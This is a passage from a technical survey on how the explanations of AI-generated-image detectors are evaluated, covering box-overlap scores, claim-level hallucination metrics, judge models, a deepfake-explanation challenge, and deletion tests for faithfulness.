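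The numbers from text-only models do not carry over to such detectors, because the studies by Lanham, Garcia, Wan and Cox, the multilingual evaluation and Anthropic's hint experiment all used questions in words, and many of the models were small or are now old. The general pattern does carry over, and the experiments with images broadly agree with it. A model's answer depends less on its written reasoning when the model can reach the answer without it. A detector given a clean file full of pixel traces is therefore likely to reach its verdict early, and its explanation is likely to add little. With a compressed file, the detector has to compare the bollard's shadow with its neighbours and with the position of the sun. That task is closer to counting the red circles, so the written comparison has a better chance of affecting the verdict.

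## Comparing the regions a model cites with regions people marked

When a detector draws a box around a bollard's shadow, anyone with the photo can check the box. Researchers usually ask people to mark whatever looks wrong in the picture, then measure how closely the detector's box matches their marks. This tests whether the explanation is grounded in the picture, or at least whether people see a flaw in the same place. Researchers have also trained detectors to draw boxes where people would, and to inspect the boxed regions up close before answering.

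### Scoring a box or a heatmap

The most common score is intersection over union (IoU), the area two regions share divided by the total area they cover together. It is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap. Suppose the detector's box around the shadow is 100 by 100 pixels, and a person draws a box of the same size 50 pixels to the right. Each box covers 10,000 pixels, and they share 5,000. Together they cover 15,000, so the IoU is 5,000/15,000, or about 0.33.

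IoU depends on a box's size as well as its position. A 50-by-50 box that lies entirely within the person's box has an IoU of only 2,500/10,000, or 0.25, which is lower than the shifted box's IoU.

Pixel-level precision and recall separate these two kinds of error. Precision is the share of the detector's pixels that fall inside the human mark, and recall is the share of the human mark that the detector covers. The shifted box has 50% precision and 50% recall, while the small box has 100% precision and 25% recall. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, is 0.50 for the shifted box and 0.40 for the small one.

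A heatmap has no edges, so researchers either keep only the pixels above some threshold or use the pointing test, which checks whether the hottest pixel falls inside the marked region. The pointing score is the share of images where it does. The test uses only that one pixel of the map, and it is easy to pass when the marked region is large. If people marked 40% of an image, a random point would land inside the region 40% of the time.

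### Boxes before the verdict

Ji, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *FakeXplain*, trained a detector on regions that people had marked. They collected 8,772 pictures from 28 image generators and recruited 23 annotators with some experience of photography. The annotators drew a box around each region that looked fake and wrote a short reason, such as that a hermit crab had six legs instead of ten. Their instructions were to mark regions that would let an observer clearly tell that the picture was not an authentic photograph. Each picture has 5.42 boxes on average.

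As a check, the researchers marked a sample of the pictures themselves and discarded all the work of any annotator whose boxes had an average IoU below 20% with theirs. In the finished collection, the annotators' boxes had an IoU of 42.35% with the researchers'. Trained people who follow the same instructions therefore differ a good deal about where a picture looks fake.

The detector is a fine-tuned vision-language model. It lists its boxes with a reason for each, adds tags for broader faults such as wrong texture, and then gives its verdict. The explanation is therefore pre-hoc, but the verdict may depend on it only trivially, through whether there are any boxes. Only generated pictures had boxes in the training data, and the prompt instructs the model to say so if it finds no obvious errors. Once the detector starts its first box, it is almost certain to answer "AI-generated", whatever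 the box contains.

After the detector had learned to imitate the annotations, Ji and colleagues continued with reinforcement learning. Each response earned:

reward = (1 if the verdict is right) + (1 if the format is right) + *w* × min(1, 1.1 × IoU)

The weight *w* rose steadily from 0.5 to 1 during training. At the end, a correct, well-formatted response with an IoU of 0.36 would earn about 2.40, and the same response with its boxes in the wrong places would earn 2.00. The researchers raised the weight gradually because, when it was 1 from the start, models tended to draw many small fragments that earned a high IoU without capturing meaningful regions.

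The table shows the results for versions with 32 billion parameters. Accuracy covers real and generated pictures, and IoU covers only generated ones.

| Training | Accuracy | IoU with human boxes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.4% | 4.4% |
| Imitation only | 89.3% | 4.3% |
| Imitation, then rewards with *w* fixed at 0.5 | 97.4% | 22.3% |
| Imitation, then rewards with *w* fixed at 1 | 93.7% | 26.5% |
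| Imitation, then rewards with *w* rising | 98.2% | 36.0% |

The detector's IoU was 36.0%, but even the annotators reached only 42.35% against the researchers' boxes. The two figures come from different comparisons, so the gap between them is only a rough guide to how the detector compares with people. The detector also tends to outline smaller regions than people do, which lowers its IoU even when it has found the same flaw. A separate group of people compared the detector's boxes and reasons with the annotators' and preferred the annotators' in 52.9% of the votes that expressed a preference.

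The table also shows that a detector can be accurate without marking the regions people mark. After imitation alone, it was 89.3% accurate, although its boxes matched the human ones no better than before training. With *w* fixed at 0.5, it was nearly as accurate as the best version but had a much lower IoU. The detector may have been using regions that people overlooked, or its verdicts may not have depended on the boxes.

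Training on the marks did help with unfamiliar pictures. A version trained only on the labels "real" and "generated" was right 93.7% of the time on Ji and colleagues' own pictures, but only 60% to 64% of the time on three outside collections. The full detector scored 80% to 87% on those collections. This is good evidence that a network trained on marked flaws learns something that carries over to new generators. As with Hopf's detector, however, a benefit from training does not show that the trained model uses its explanation to classify a picture.

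### A second look before the final verdict

A box could be more useful if the detector used it to examine the image again. *Locate-Then-Examine* (Ji, Hong et al., 2026) presents a detector that does this in two steps. The model first receives the whole image and outputs a provisional verdict, a preliminary explanation and boxes around regions that deserve a closer look. A program crops those regions, and the model receives the crops with the whole image and a reminder of its provisional verdict. It then writes a new explanation and a final verdict. The new explanation is pre-hoc relative to the final verdict, but it comes after the provisional one.

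In one example, the model first called a photo of a building fake because the windows had an unnatural glow and lacked detail. Given an enlarged view of the windows, it wrote that they looked genuine and correctly changed its verdict to "real".

*Zoom-In to Sort AI-Generated Images Out* (Ji, Yan and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of this work, includes several experiments that isolate the effect of the second look. The table shows three of them for the 32-billion-parameter model.

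| Version | Accuracy of first verdict | Accuracy of final verdict | Verdicts changed | Share of changes that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 87.3% | 97.2% | 10.9% | 95.6% |
| Random crops in the second step | 87.3% | 84.2% | 19.6% | 42.1% |
| Training also rewarded the first verdict | 94.8% | 94.4% | 7.4% | 47.3% |

In the full system, the second look corrected about 104 verdicts in every 1,000 and made about 5 correct ones wrong, raising accuracy from 87.3% to 97.2%. But this gain overstates the benefit of the second look, because training had never rewarded the model for getting its first verdict right. When the researchers rewarded both verdicts, the first reached 94.8% accuracy and the second look slightly lowered it. They suggest that this model became too cautious about proposing regions.

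Another version gave its explanation, boxes and verdict in a single pass and was right 91.4% of the time. Looking again therefore improves this model's accuracy by between 2.4 and 5.8 points, depending on which one-step verdict is the fairer comparison. For a seven-billion-parameter version, it improved accuracy by 3.6 points over a single pass.

The experiment with random crops is better evidence that the crops affect the verdict, because random crops made the detector less accurate than it was before it processed any. It evidently responds to what the crops contain, or at least to whether they resemble the crops from its training. Not every model does. In *Learning to Focus* (2026), a model that answers questions about photos still got most of a selected set right when noise replaced the regions it had cropped.

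The detector in *Locate-Then-Examine* had an IoU of 35.9% in the earlier version, almost the same as FakeXplain's. But the reference boxes in *Locate-Then-Examine* came from models rather than people. According to its supplement, GPT-4o received each image with its correct label and wrote reasons for that label, and a second model drew boxes to fit the reasons. The score therefore measures agreement with other models' post-hoc explanations.

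The overlap reward in training also did not penalize missed flaws. It scored each of the detector's boxes against the reference box it overlapped most, then averaged the scores. If the reference marked three flaws, a detector that boxed one perfectly and missed the other two would get the maximum score, and adding a second box in the wrong place would halve it. The larger model did not exploit this in practice, since it drew 3.58 boxes per image on average.

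*ForensicZoom* (2026) describes a fake-face detector that chooses whether to zoom in. It zoomed in on 4% of the faces that looked easy at first glance and 47% of the hard ones. This fits the general pattern that a model relies on further reasoning mainly when its first pass has not settled the answer. The training stage that introduced zooming raised the share of fakes it caught from 93.7% to 96.9%, but that stage also introduced reinforcement learning, so zooming may account for only part of the gain.

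### Choosing which parts of a face to examine

In *VIGIL*, Li, Xu and Chen (2026) had their detector plan its inspection before carrying it out. It describes the whole face, lists the parts it will inspect, such as the mouth or the left eyebrow, discusses each one and then concludes. Two specialist networks measure frequency patterns and fine pixel detail in eight parts of the face. The language model receives the measurements for a part only when it reaches that part in the inspection, so they should not determine which parts it lists. However, it receives a summary of the measurements for the whole face from the start, and this summary gives more weight to parts with unusual frequencies.

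This design partly addresses the problem Hopf and colleagues described, that a language model uses specialist features it cannot put into words. VIGIL's model can at least link each measurement to a part of the face. But a reader still cannot check everything it writes. In one example, the detector first describes a portrait as convincing, then reverses its verdict because of "periodic anomalies" in the mouth's frequency pattern, which nobody can see by looking at the mouth.

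Before reinforcement learning, the detector averaged 90.6% accuracy over five levels of difficulty, compared with 86.1% for a version that did not reason part by part. That version also lacked the measurements for individual parts, so the 4.5-point difference reflects both changes. When Li and colleagues withheld the specialist measurements from both versions, reasoning part by part raised accuracy from 82.2% to 85.0%, which is a cleaner estimate of its effect.

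One of the training rewards is meant to stop the model from choosing a conclusion and then inventing evidence for it. A separate language model reads the evidence without the answer and predicts the label, and the detector earns the reward if this prediction matches its own verdict and the verdict is correct. The reward ensures that the text supports the verdict, but not that the verdict came from the text, because a detector that chose its verdict first and then wrote a one-sided case for it would also earn the reward.

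Another reward depends on whether the planned parts are visible in the image and whether the detector then examines them. This rules out a claim about a mouth hidden behind a scarf, but not a claim that a normal mouth is distorted. Li and colleagues do not compare the chosen parts with human marks.

### Where people point and where heatmaps point

Poletti, Ilyes and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Images*, compared human marks with heatmaps from detectors that give no written reasons. They trained four detectors and applied 16 saliency methods to them. They then showed 52 generated images to 100 people, who each picked one or two points per image that seemed to show traces of AI generation and explained their choice in writing. The researchers drew a circle around each point and summed the circles to make a human heatmap for each image.

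To compare a human heatmap *H* with a detector's heatmap *M*, they used cosine similarity, where *i* runs over the pixels:

similarity = Σᵢ *H*ᵢ*M*ᵢ / (√Σᵢ *H*ᵢ² × √Σᵢ *M*ᵢ²)

The score is 1 when two maps have the same pattern and 0 when they don't overlap. The two shifted boxes, treated as heatmaps, would score 0.5.

The detectors' heatmaps agreed best with people's responses on images without people in them. When an image included a person, 69.7% of responses picked something on that person, most often the face or hands, while the heatmaps tended to lie elsewhere. Agreement was also low for images from DALL-E 2, even though this older generator's mistakes are easier to see. The detectors apparently relied on something else in those images.

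The researchers then made separate human heatmaps for each type of written reason. For complaints about perspective, lighting and reflections, which would include the bollard's shadow, the highest similarity for any combination of detector and saliency method was 0.29. For complaints about the background, it was 0.18. Poletti and colleagues conclude that the detectors use combinations of low-level features instead of single concepts that people would name. They expect this to make it hard to train detectors on written explanations.

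The scores for single types of reason should be read with caution because each of these heatmaps is made from fewer points than the combined ones. They therefore cover less of the image, and a detector's broad heatmap will match them less well regardless of what evidence the detector uses. Combining all the reasons about visual quality gave a score of 0.47. A fair test would also need a trivial control, such as a map that always marks the centre, where photographers and image generators usually put the subject.

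Poletti and colleagues say they are measuring plausibility. They leave faithfulness aside because they think the original papers on the 16 methods have already established it. That is doubtful, since faithfulness can vary by model and task, and the 16 methods disagreed when applied to the same detector. Most of the methods that use a network's internal feature maps produced similar heatmaps, but two other methods, SHAP and occlusion sensitivity, produced distinctly different ones. Choosing the heatmap that most resembles human marks will produce explanations that people understand, but the resemblance is not evidence that the heatmap is faithful to the detector.

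### Why a fully synthetic image has no single right region

A tumour in a chest X-ray has a definite location, which radiologists can try to mark. An edit to one part of a photo has a definite location too. Cai, Wang and colleagues made 150,000 images with such edits for *Zooming In on Fakes* (2025). Their pipeline creates a mask of each region before forging it, so they know which area was altered without needing people to mark it.

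If an image generator made the whole street scene, every part of it contains generated pixels, including the pavement and sky as well as the shadow, so no region is the only correct one to mark. The human marks show only where somebody noticed a flaw. The best fakes may have few noticeable flaws, and *FakeXplain* acknowledges that annotators had trouble finding a decisive region in some images. It treats generated images with no describable flaw as a separate problem outside its scope.

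Some flaws are also inconsistencies between parts of an image. Suppose the bollard's shadow points left and the cyclist's points right. One annotator draws a box around the first shadow and another around the second. Both have noticed the same contradiction, but their boxes don't overlap, so the IoU is 0.

The annotators in both studies worked only with generated pictures, and their task was to find signs that the pictures were generated. Their marks are therefore also post-hoc explanations. They record the reasons people find when they already know a picture is generated, which may differ from what would have made them suspicious of the same picture in a news feed.

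In *Defake-o3*, Deng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid penalising a detector for finding a flaw that no annotator marked. They had a vision-language model propose boxes with reasons, and three people judged each proposal valid or invalid. A valid proposal had to describe the contents of the box accurately and name a flaw more specific to generated images than, say, smooth skin, which retouched photos also have. They then trained a second model to predict these judgements. Its predictions made up half of the reward for a detector's boxes, and the other half still came from matching reference annotations.

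Under this scheme, a box around either shadow can count as valid. If the detector finds no clear local flaw, it may also call an image fake with only a general description and no box, which is sensible when the evidence is spread over the whole frame. But the three judges looked at the image and the claim, so their votes are about whether the image supports the claim and cannot show what determined the detector's verdict.

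### Why a matching box may not be the reason for the verdict

Even perfect agreement with human marks would not show that the classifier used the marked region. A detector that relied on compression history could still box the shadow exactly where an annotator did and get an IoU of 1. Another detector might rely on an odd texture in the road and box the road. Its IoU with the annotator's mark would be 0, even though the box would correctly show what the detector used.

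A faithful report could score badly even if it included the shadow. If a detector relied on faint pixel statistics across a 512-by-512-pixel image, the faithful box would cover the entire image. Its IoU with a 100-by-100-pixel region marked by a person would be 10,000/262,144, or about 0.04, roughly what the untrained model in *FakeXplain* scored.

Jacovi and Goldberg's objection to comparisons with human reasons is stronger when the comparison becomes a training reward. The overlap rewards in *FakeXplain* and *Locate-Then-Examine* are the same whether or not a box influenced the verdict. A detector that sometimes relies on pixel traces would get a higher reward for boxing a shadow that people are likely to mark than for reporting that it had used the whole frame. Training may also change which evidence the detector uses, so that its verdicts come to depend on visible flaws, and the better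 accuracy on unfamiliar generators suggests that some of this happens. IoU could rise in either case, so distinguishing them requires removing or altering the region to see whether the verdict changes.

Whether a box shows the evidence the detector used matters little to some users. A journalist can use a box that people agree with to show readers a visible flaw in a fake picture, even if the detector reached its verdict some other way. It matters more to someone who wants to contest the verdict, such as the marketplace customer.

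## Grading written explanations against the image

A box around the bollard's shadow marks where the detector supposedly found evidence, but not what is supposed to be wrong there. The written explanation beside it might describe a flaw in the shadow's direction, softness or colour, and each description could be true or false of the same pixels. To grade the explanation, someone has to identify its claims and check each one against the image or a list of flaws that people have already found.

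The easiest method skips both steps and compares the explanation with a reference text for the same image. BLEU, a score from machine translation, counts the short runs of words that the two texts share. BERTScore compares numerical representations of the words, so it can also match synonyms. Neither uses the image. "The shadow at the lower left is wrong" and "the shadow at the lower right is wrong" would count as close matches, although they refer to opposite sides of the photo.

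*Pixels Don't Lie (But Your Detector Might)* (Kuckreja, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) shows how little these scores can distinguish between explanations. Explanations from a Qwen model with 2 billion parameters averaged a BERTScore of 0.59, and those from one with 235 billion averaged 0.60. A grader with access to the images rated the same two sets 2.36 and 3.59 out of 5.

### Counting supported claims

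*TriDF* (Jiang-Lin, Huang and colleagues, 2025) checks explanations one claim at a time. Annotators used a fixed list to record the artifacts they found in deepfakes of people. Some artifacts on the list are quality faults, such as blur or an unnatural texture, and others take common sense to spot, such as impossible anatomy or unreadable text. After a detector writes its explanation, a separate language model records whether the explanation claims each artifact on the list.

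This produces two sets for each fake: *R*, the artifacts that the explanation claims, and *Y*, the artifacts that the annotators marked. Two scores compare them:

coverage = |*R* ∩ *Y*| / |*Y*|

CHAIR = 1 − |*R* ∩ *Y*| / |*R*|

Coverage is the share of annotated artifacts that the explanation mentions. CHAIR is the share of claimed artifacts that the annotations do not support. Researchers first used CHAIR to count objects that image captions mentioned but the images did not contain. The hallucination rate is the share of explanations with at least one unsupported claim.

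Suppose an explanation names ten artifacts from the list, the annotators marked eight, and six appear in both sets. Coverage is 6/8, or 0.75, and CHAIR is 1 − 6/10, or 0.40. The explanation counts as hallucinated, as it would if none of its ten claims matched the annotations. A shorter explanation with only four claims, all annotated, would have a coverage of 0.50 and a CHAIR of 0, and would not count as hallucinated. TriDF also combines coverage and CHAIR into one score that gives more weight to avoiding unsupported claims. The short explanation scores 0.83 and the long one 0.63.

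CHAIR counts a claim as unsupported if the annotators did not mark it, so a detector that finds a real flaw they overlooked gets a worse score. An invented flaw that matches nothing on the list does not affect the score, because the language model discards it first.

CHAIR is also automatically set to 1 as a penalty if the explanation claims no artifact on the list, or if the detector calls a fake image real. The second penalty has a large effect on the results. In one prompt, Jiang-Lin and colleagues told the detector that the image was fake and asked only for its artifacts. In another, they asked for a verdict first and then the artifacts. The table shows the scores for images.

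| Model | Coverage, told it is fake | CHAIR, told it is fake | Accuracy, not told | Coverage, not told | CHAIR, not told |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.55 | 0.54 | 73% | 0.42 | 0.56 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 62% | 0.40 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5 | 0.44 | 0.65 | 66% | 0.27 | 0.70 |
| InternVL-3.5-8B | 0.43 | 0.58 | 42% | 0.03 | 0.97 |

Even when the models knew the image was fake, more than half of their claims had no support in the annotations, and over 90% of their explanations included at least one such claim. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found the most annotated artifacts, but its answers were about twice as long as other models'.

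InternVL's CHAIR was 0.97, but only 0.58 when the model was told that the images were fake. Most of the difference probably comes from the penalty for calling fakes real, so the higher score probably doesn't mean that the explanations were almost entirely invented.

Jiang-Lin and colleagues' experiment can't support their conclusion that hallucination can severely disrupt a model's decisions, because the prompt required the verdict before the list of artifacts, so an invented artifact came too late to affect the verdict. The penalty also guarantees some association between a high CHAIR and poor detection. Their more reliable finding is that some models identified artifacts correctly when told an image was fake, but called the same kind of image real when they had to classify it without being told.

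### Newer models and false alarms

Models from 2026 detect visible flaws much better in some cases, but they still often misdescribe them. *SalArt-VQA* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses multiple-choice questions to avoid having to interpret free text. Each of its 475 flawed images has one obvious artifact, such as an extra finger. Models answer four separate questions about whether there is an artifact, which part of the picture contains it, which box surrounds it and which description fits it. *SalArt-VQA* also includes 356 real photos with similar content.

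| | Noticed the artifact | All four answers right | Correctly found no artifact in a real photo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.4% | 53.3% | 50.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.6% | 11.8% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 | 4.6% | 1.9% | 100% |
| People | 100% | 100% | 99.5% |

Gemini detected nearly every artifact but also reported one in about half of the real photos. GPT-5.4 never raised a false alarm but missed almost every artifact. None of the 20 models in the study combined high sensitivity with few false alarms.

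The researchers used another 119 generated images to test whether models would reject a false description. Each was the original of a picture to which they later added a flaw, and the right answer to the last three questions was always "none of these". Gemini did not answer all three correctly for any image. The wording of the questions may have encouraged it to pick another answer, but a user who asks a detector what is wrong with a picture encourages it in a similar way.

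These results make claims of error-free explanations hard to accept without a careful check. *Beyond Generation* (2026), a study of GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and other models on generated faces, reports no hallucinations, but acknowledges that it relied on one auditor for this finding and recommends using several.

### Inspecting regions before judging

If models invent flaws because they write from habit, making them examine particular places in the image first might help. *Look Before You Judge* (Chen, Ta and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to do this without retraining the model, based on how much attention the model gives to each image patch as it writes.

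The model first writes a short response to the photo. The system then runs the same words through the model with a blurred copy of the photo, so any change in attention comes from the blurring. If a patch loses attention, the model was responding to fine detail there, such as the crisp edge of the bollard's shadow. The system keeps the 15% of patches with the strongest response, joins neighbouring ones and selects up to three regions.

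Next, the system shifts some of the model's attention to one region at a time and asks it to report any local irregularity with a level of confidence, but not to give a verdict. The system then discards weak and duplicate observations. Finally, the model receives the whole image with the remaining observations, which the prompt presents as tentative, and gives its verdict. The regional observations are pre-hoc because the model makes them before the verdict.

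The table shows results on TriDF's images, without and with the method.

| Model | Accuracy | Coverage | CHAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL-3.5-8B | 0.42 → 0.55 | 0.03 → 0.22 | 0.97 → 0.64 |
| InternVL-3.5-14B | 0.42 → 0.53 | 0.04 → 0.20 | 0.98 → 0.80 |
| MiMo-VL-7B | 0.57 → 0.61 | 0.23 → 0.11 | 0.65 → 0.65 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.62 → 0.64 | 0.26 → 0.19 | 0.81 → 0.76 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.70 → 0.70 | 0.07 → 0.11 | 0.94 → 0.87 |

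The two InternVL models improved most, but they initially classified most fakes as real. When the smaller one was simply told that the images were fake, it had a CHAIR of 0.58 and a coverage of 0.43, both better than with the method. Much of its improvement may therefore come from recognising more fakes and avoiding the penalty, with little change in how accurately it describes them.

Coverage fell for MiMo-VL and Qwen3-VL, which Chen and colleagues interpret as a shift towards fewer, better-supported claims. That interpretation fits Qwen3-VL, whose CHAIR improved. MiMo-VL's coverage halved while its CHAIR stayed the same, although the share of its explanations with at least one unsupported claim fell from 87% to 73%.

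Control experiments on the smaller InternVL model help to separate the effect of giving evidence first from the effect of inspecting the image. Prompting the model to give evidence before its verdict raised accuracy from 42% to 51%, which is most of the total gain, but CHAIR fell only to 0.85, so most of what the model wrote was still unsupported. Letting the model choose its own regions to describe, without shifting its attention, gave a CHAIR of 0.89.

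Shifting the model's attention made the larger difference to its claims. When the researchers used the eyes, nose and mouth in every picture instead of the blur-based regions, CHAIR was 0.67, close to the full method's 0.64. TriDF consists of pictures of people, so the face is a good place to look. Finding regions by blurring may matter more for a street scene, where no fixed list of regions would include the bollard.

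Chen and colleagues say that the selected regions are proposals for inspection and do not identify what caused the verdict. The method increases the time per image from 13.5 to about 20 seconds and requires access to the model's internal attention weights. It can fail when the evidence is diffuse. In one manipulated railway scene, the model detected a blurred background but treated it as possibly ordinary camera focus and classified the picture as authentic.

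### Training a model to grade explanations

A fixed list of artifacts can't cover every flaw, and annotating each new image is expensive. Several groups therefore use a judge model, a vision-language model that takes an image and an explanation and grades the explanation. Kuckreja and colleagues trained one called DeepfakeJudge.

Their annotators, who knew which images were fake, drew boxes around the flaws and described them briefly. A language model turned these notes into full explanations, which served as examples of a top rating. Another model wrote deliberately worse versions for each lower rating. A checker graded these versions without relying on the intended rating, and the system rewrote any version whose grade didn't match. The researchers then trained models with three and seven billion parameters to predict the ratings. When these models grade a detector's reasons, they also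 receive the image's true label, which shows whether the detector's verdict is right.

The larger judge's ratings correlated at 0.95 with human ratings, where 1 is perfect, and it agreed with people 98.9% of the time on which of two explanations was better. These figures overstate the judge's accuracy for two reasons. Two experts graded 100 items for each task, and the researchers kept only the items on which the experts agreed, which removed the hardest cases. The items also resembled the training data. Special training may not be essential, because the 235-billion-parameter Qwen model agreed with people on 99.4% of the same pairs without it.

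General-purpose models are less accurate judges of a broader set of explanations. Yang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI-Generated Image Detection RewardBench*, collected about 3,000 pairs of answers from seven detectors. Each answer began with "real" or "fake" and then gave reasons, so the explanations were post-hoc. Annotators could prefer either answer, call a tie or reject both. When annotators picked a winner, the best model judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, agreed with them 88.8% of the time. Two annotators agreed with each other on 98.3% of the pairs where both picked a winner.

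With all four options, the best judge matched the human choice 68.9% of the time, and the two annotators agreed with each other 68.0% of the time. Models and people therefore both struggle to decide whether an explanation is good enough, though people are better at choosing between two explanations.

### What a judge's approval measures

A judge model trained on human ratings predicts which explanations people would approve of. It therefore measures plausibility, so Jacovi and Goldberg's objection to using human ratings to test faithfulness applies to it too.

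Results from both studies support the objection. In the RewardBench study, GPT-4o was the most accurate detector, at 92.3%, but annotators preferred its answers in only 33% of its decided comparisons. Gemini 2.5 Pro was 78.9% accurate and won 94% of the time. This is partly by design, because the researchers told annotators to look past the verdict and credit a well-formed argument even if it was wrong. When the researchers added explanations written by people, these ranked below both Gemini models' explanations, which the researchers attribute to Gemini's answers being longer and more detailed.

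Kuckreja and colleagues asked ten people to compare explanations from four sources on several qualities, including faithfulness. The participants preferred explanations from the researchers' own annotation process for 70% of the images. No detector had used the evidence in those explanations to reach a verdict, so they had no decision to be faithful to. The participants were presumably rating how well the text matched the image.

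Yang and colleagues acknowledge that human preference is a limited standard, but argue that it is the only workable one because no objective measure of explanation quality exists. This is a good defence of using people to assess grounding. Raters can look at the photo and reject a claim about a sixth finger that isn't there, and the study's instructions told them to penalise such inventions. If a judge learns to do the same, its scores measure more than persuasiveness. The argument doesn't apply to faithfulness, which researchers can test without relying on anyone's opinion.

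### A public contest in explanation

The Explainable Deepfake Detection Challenge, at the 2026 ACM Multimedia conference, tested detection and explanation together on a much larger scale. It used part of *XPlainVerse* (2026), a collection of a million real and manipulated images with written explanations. For each of 200,000 test images, teams had to submit a verdict, a detailed explanation for specialists and a simple one for everyone else.

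In *Explainable Deepfake Detection Challenge* (Narang, Kuckreja and colleagues, 2026), half of the final score is the detection F1, averaged over real and fake images. The other half is for the explanations, and 60% of that half is based on grounding and 40% on readability and similarity to reference texts.

To measure grounding, a language model lists the objects and pieces of evidence in the submitted explanation and in the reference, then checks whether the other text supports each item. These checks produce an entity F1 and an evidence F1. Suppose the reference says that the bollard's shadow points the wrong way. A submission that says this about the cyclist's shadow instead has the right kind of evidence but the wrong object, a difference that BERTScore could easily miss.

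The grounding score still compares one text with another. A detector that cites a real flaw missing from the single reference gets no credit, as Dragar and colleagues point out.

| Team | Detection F1 | Entity F1 | Evidence F1 | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel Sleuth | 0.942 | 0.528 | 0.421 | 0.761 |
| Antvengers | 0.948 | 0.508 | 0.394 | 0.755 |
| MSUteam | 0.934 | 0.499 | 0.393 | 0.746 |
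| Team1 | 0.917 | 0.516 | 0.402 | 0.738 |
| HIT VIRLAB | 0.926 | 0.447 | 0.344 | 0.725 |

Narang and colleagues conclude that strong detection does not necessarily produce grounded explanations. Team1 had the weakest detection of the five but the second-best grounding, while the best detector came third for grounding. The low evidence scores also support this conclusion, although they may be low partly because the references left out valid evidence.

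The result is less surprising because all five teams used specialised vision models to detect fakes and a language model to write the explanations. The ranking therefore mostly compares two separate components, and it can't show whether a single model that detects well would also explain well.

### Fixing the verdict and then explaining it

Dragar and colleagues, who came seventh on the public leaderboard, give the clearest argument for deciding the verdict before writing the explanation. They initially trained one vision-language model to write its evidence and then a verdict. On 2,000 validation images, 65% of its explanations opened with stock phrases about authenticity, and it called 44.8% of the fakes real. Once the model had begun describing a natural-looking scene, "real" was the obvious verdict, so writing the explanation first seems to have biased the result. Hopf and colleagues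 had worried about the opposite effect, in which a premature verdict biases the explanation.

A separate group of vision models was much better at the decision, with an F1 of 0.972 on another validation set, against 0.772 for the combined model. The researchers therefore let the vision models decide and passed their decision to the language model. When they gave the language model the correct label for the 2,000 images, the similarity of its explanations to the references rose from 0.698 to 0.733.

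On the full test set, their system had a detection F1 of 0.860, an entity F1 of 0.390 and an evidence F1 of 0.300. The entity and evidence scores, which measure grounding, average 0.345. The system scored 0.720 for similarity and readability, so its explanation score is 0.4 × 0.720 + 0.6 × 0.345 = 0.495. The final score is the average of the detection and explanation scores, 0.677.

The researchers also rewarded the language model for matching the reference texts. In a controlled comparison on 10,000 test images, this raised evidence F1 from 0.259 to 0.296, even though grounding was not part of the reward. For the simple explanations, the official score rose but the language became less varied. The trained model gave short, repetitive answers that overused words common in the references, such as "sticker" and "doll".

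The winning team, Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), found in *Explainable Deepfake Detection with Feature-robust Augmentation and Evidence-grounded Explanation Optimization* that 68.3% of explanations from an untrained Qwen model left out key evidence and 57.7% included irrelevant details. To reduce these errors, they made damaged copies of the reference explanations by removing evidence, adding irrelevant details or doing both, then trained their model to prefer the originals. In a test on 1,000 images, evidence F1 rose from 0.42 after ordinary training to 0.52 with this method.

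The team's stated aim is for explanations to "faithfully reflect the model's decision process". The training can't achieve that directly, because the reference texts describe flaws in the images but don't explain how the detector classified them. The language model receives only the image and the detector's label.

Filippov, Gushchin and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this limitation of their third-placed system in *MSU Team at the Explainable Deepfake Detection Challenge 2026*. They describe the language model as mostly an attachment to the detector, since it doesn't affect the decision or verify the detector's evidence. They trained the detector to mark patches that matched flaws in the written explanations, which raised its AUC from 0.898 to 0.914 on validation images. This may have made the detector rely more on flaws that people can describe. But the resulting map of suspicious patches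 isn't passed to the language model, which must find evidence independently.

In a pipeline of this kind, the explanation would be the same for any detector that gave the same label. Suppose the marketplace replaced a detector that relied on shadows with one that relied on compression history, and both called the street photo fake. The language model would receive the same photo and label. If it always chose its most probable words, it would write the same paragraph about the bollard, with the same CHAIR and evidence F1 scores, even though the basis of the verdict had changed.

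Grading the text of a pre-hoc explanation also doesn't show whether the explanation is faithful, because a detector can write equally accurate reasons whether or not its verdict depends on them. A poor grade doesn't prove that an explanation is unfaithful either, since a detector can base its verdict on a shadow and still describe that shadow incorrectly.

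## Removing or editing the cited region to see whether the verdict changes

To find out whether the bollard's shadow affected the verdict, someone has to change the shadow, run the detector again and compare the results. The test requires only a claim about a region and a detector that can be run on the edited image, so it works for both pre-hoc and post-hoc explanations.

### Keeping and deleting the cited patches

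Suppose the detector gives the street photo a fake probability of 0.95, and its explanation cites the patches that contain the shadow. A researcher hides the rest of the photo, and the probability is 0.93. The researcher then restores the photo, hides only the cited patches and gets 0.40. These results give two scores:

sufficiency = 0.95 − 0.93 = 0.02

comprehensiveness = 0.95 − 0.40 = 0.55

Sufficiency, scored this way, is how much confidence the detector loses when only the cited evidence remains, so lower is better. Comprehensiveness is how much it loses when the cited evidence is removed, so higher is better. Here the cited patches are almost enough to produce the verdict on their own, and without them the detector would classify the image as "real".

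Both scores favour large regions. A box around the entire photo has a sufficiency of 0, and hiding it removes all the image evidence. A fair comparison therefore uses regions of equal size and includes randomly chosen patches as a control.

For a heatmap, researchers often test the whole ranking of patches. In a deletion test, they remove the highest-scoring patches first and record the probability at each step. If the probability starts at 0.95 and falls to 0.40, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05 as they remove successive quarters of the photo, the area under the curve is 0.30. A worse ranking might give 0.95, 0.93, 0.90, 0.60 and 0.05, with an area of 0.73. An insertion test starts from a blank image and adds the highest-scoring patches first, so a larger area is better.

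Testing a written explanation this way requires first finding the pixels it refers to. *WeNLEX* (2026), which covers chest X-rays, gives the image and the explanation to a second model that finds the region the text describes. A poor score may therefore result from the second model marking the wrong region.

### Sanity checks and the trouble with masks

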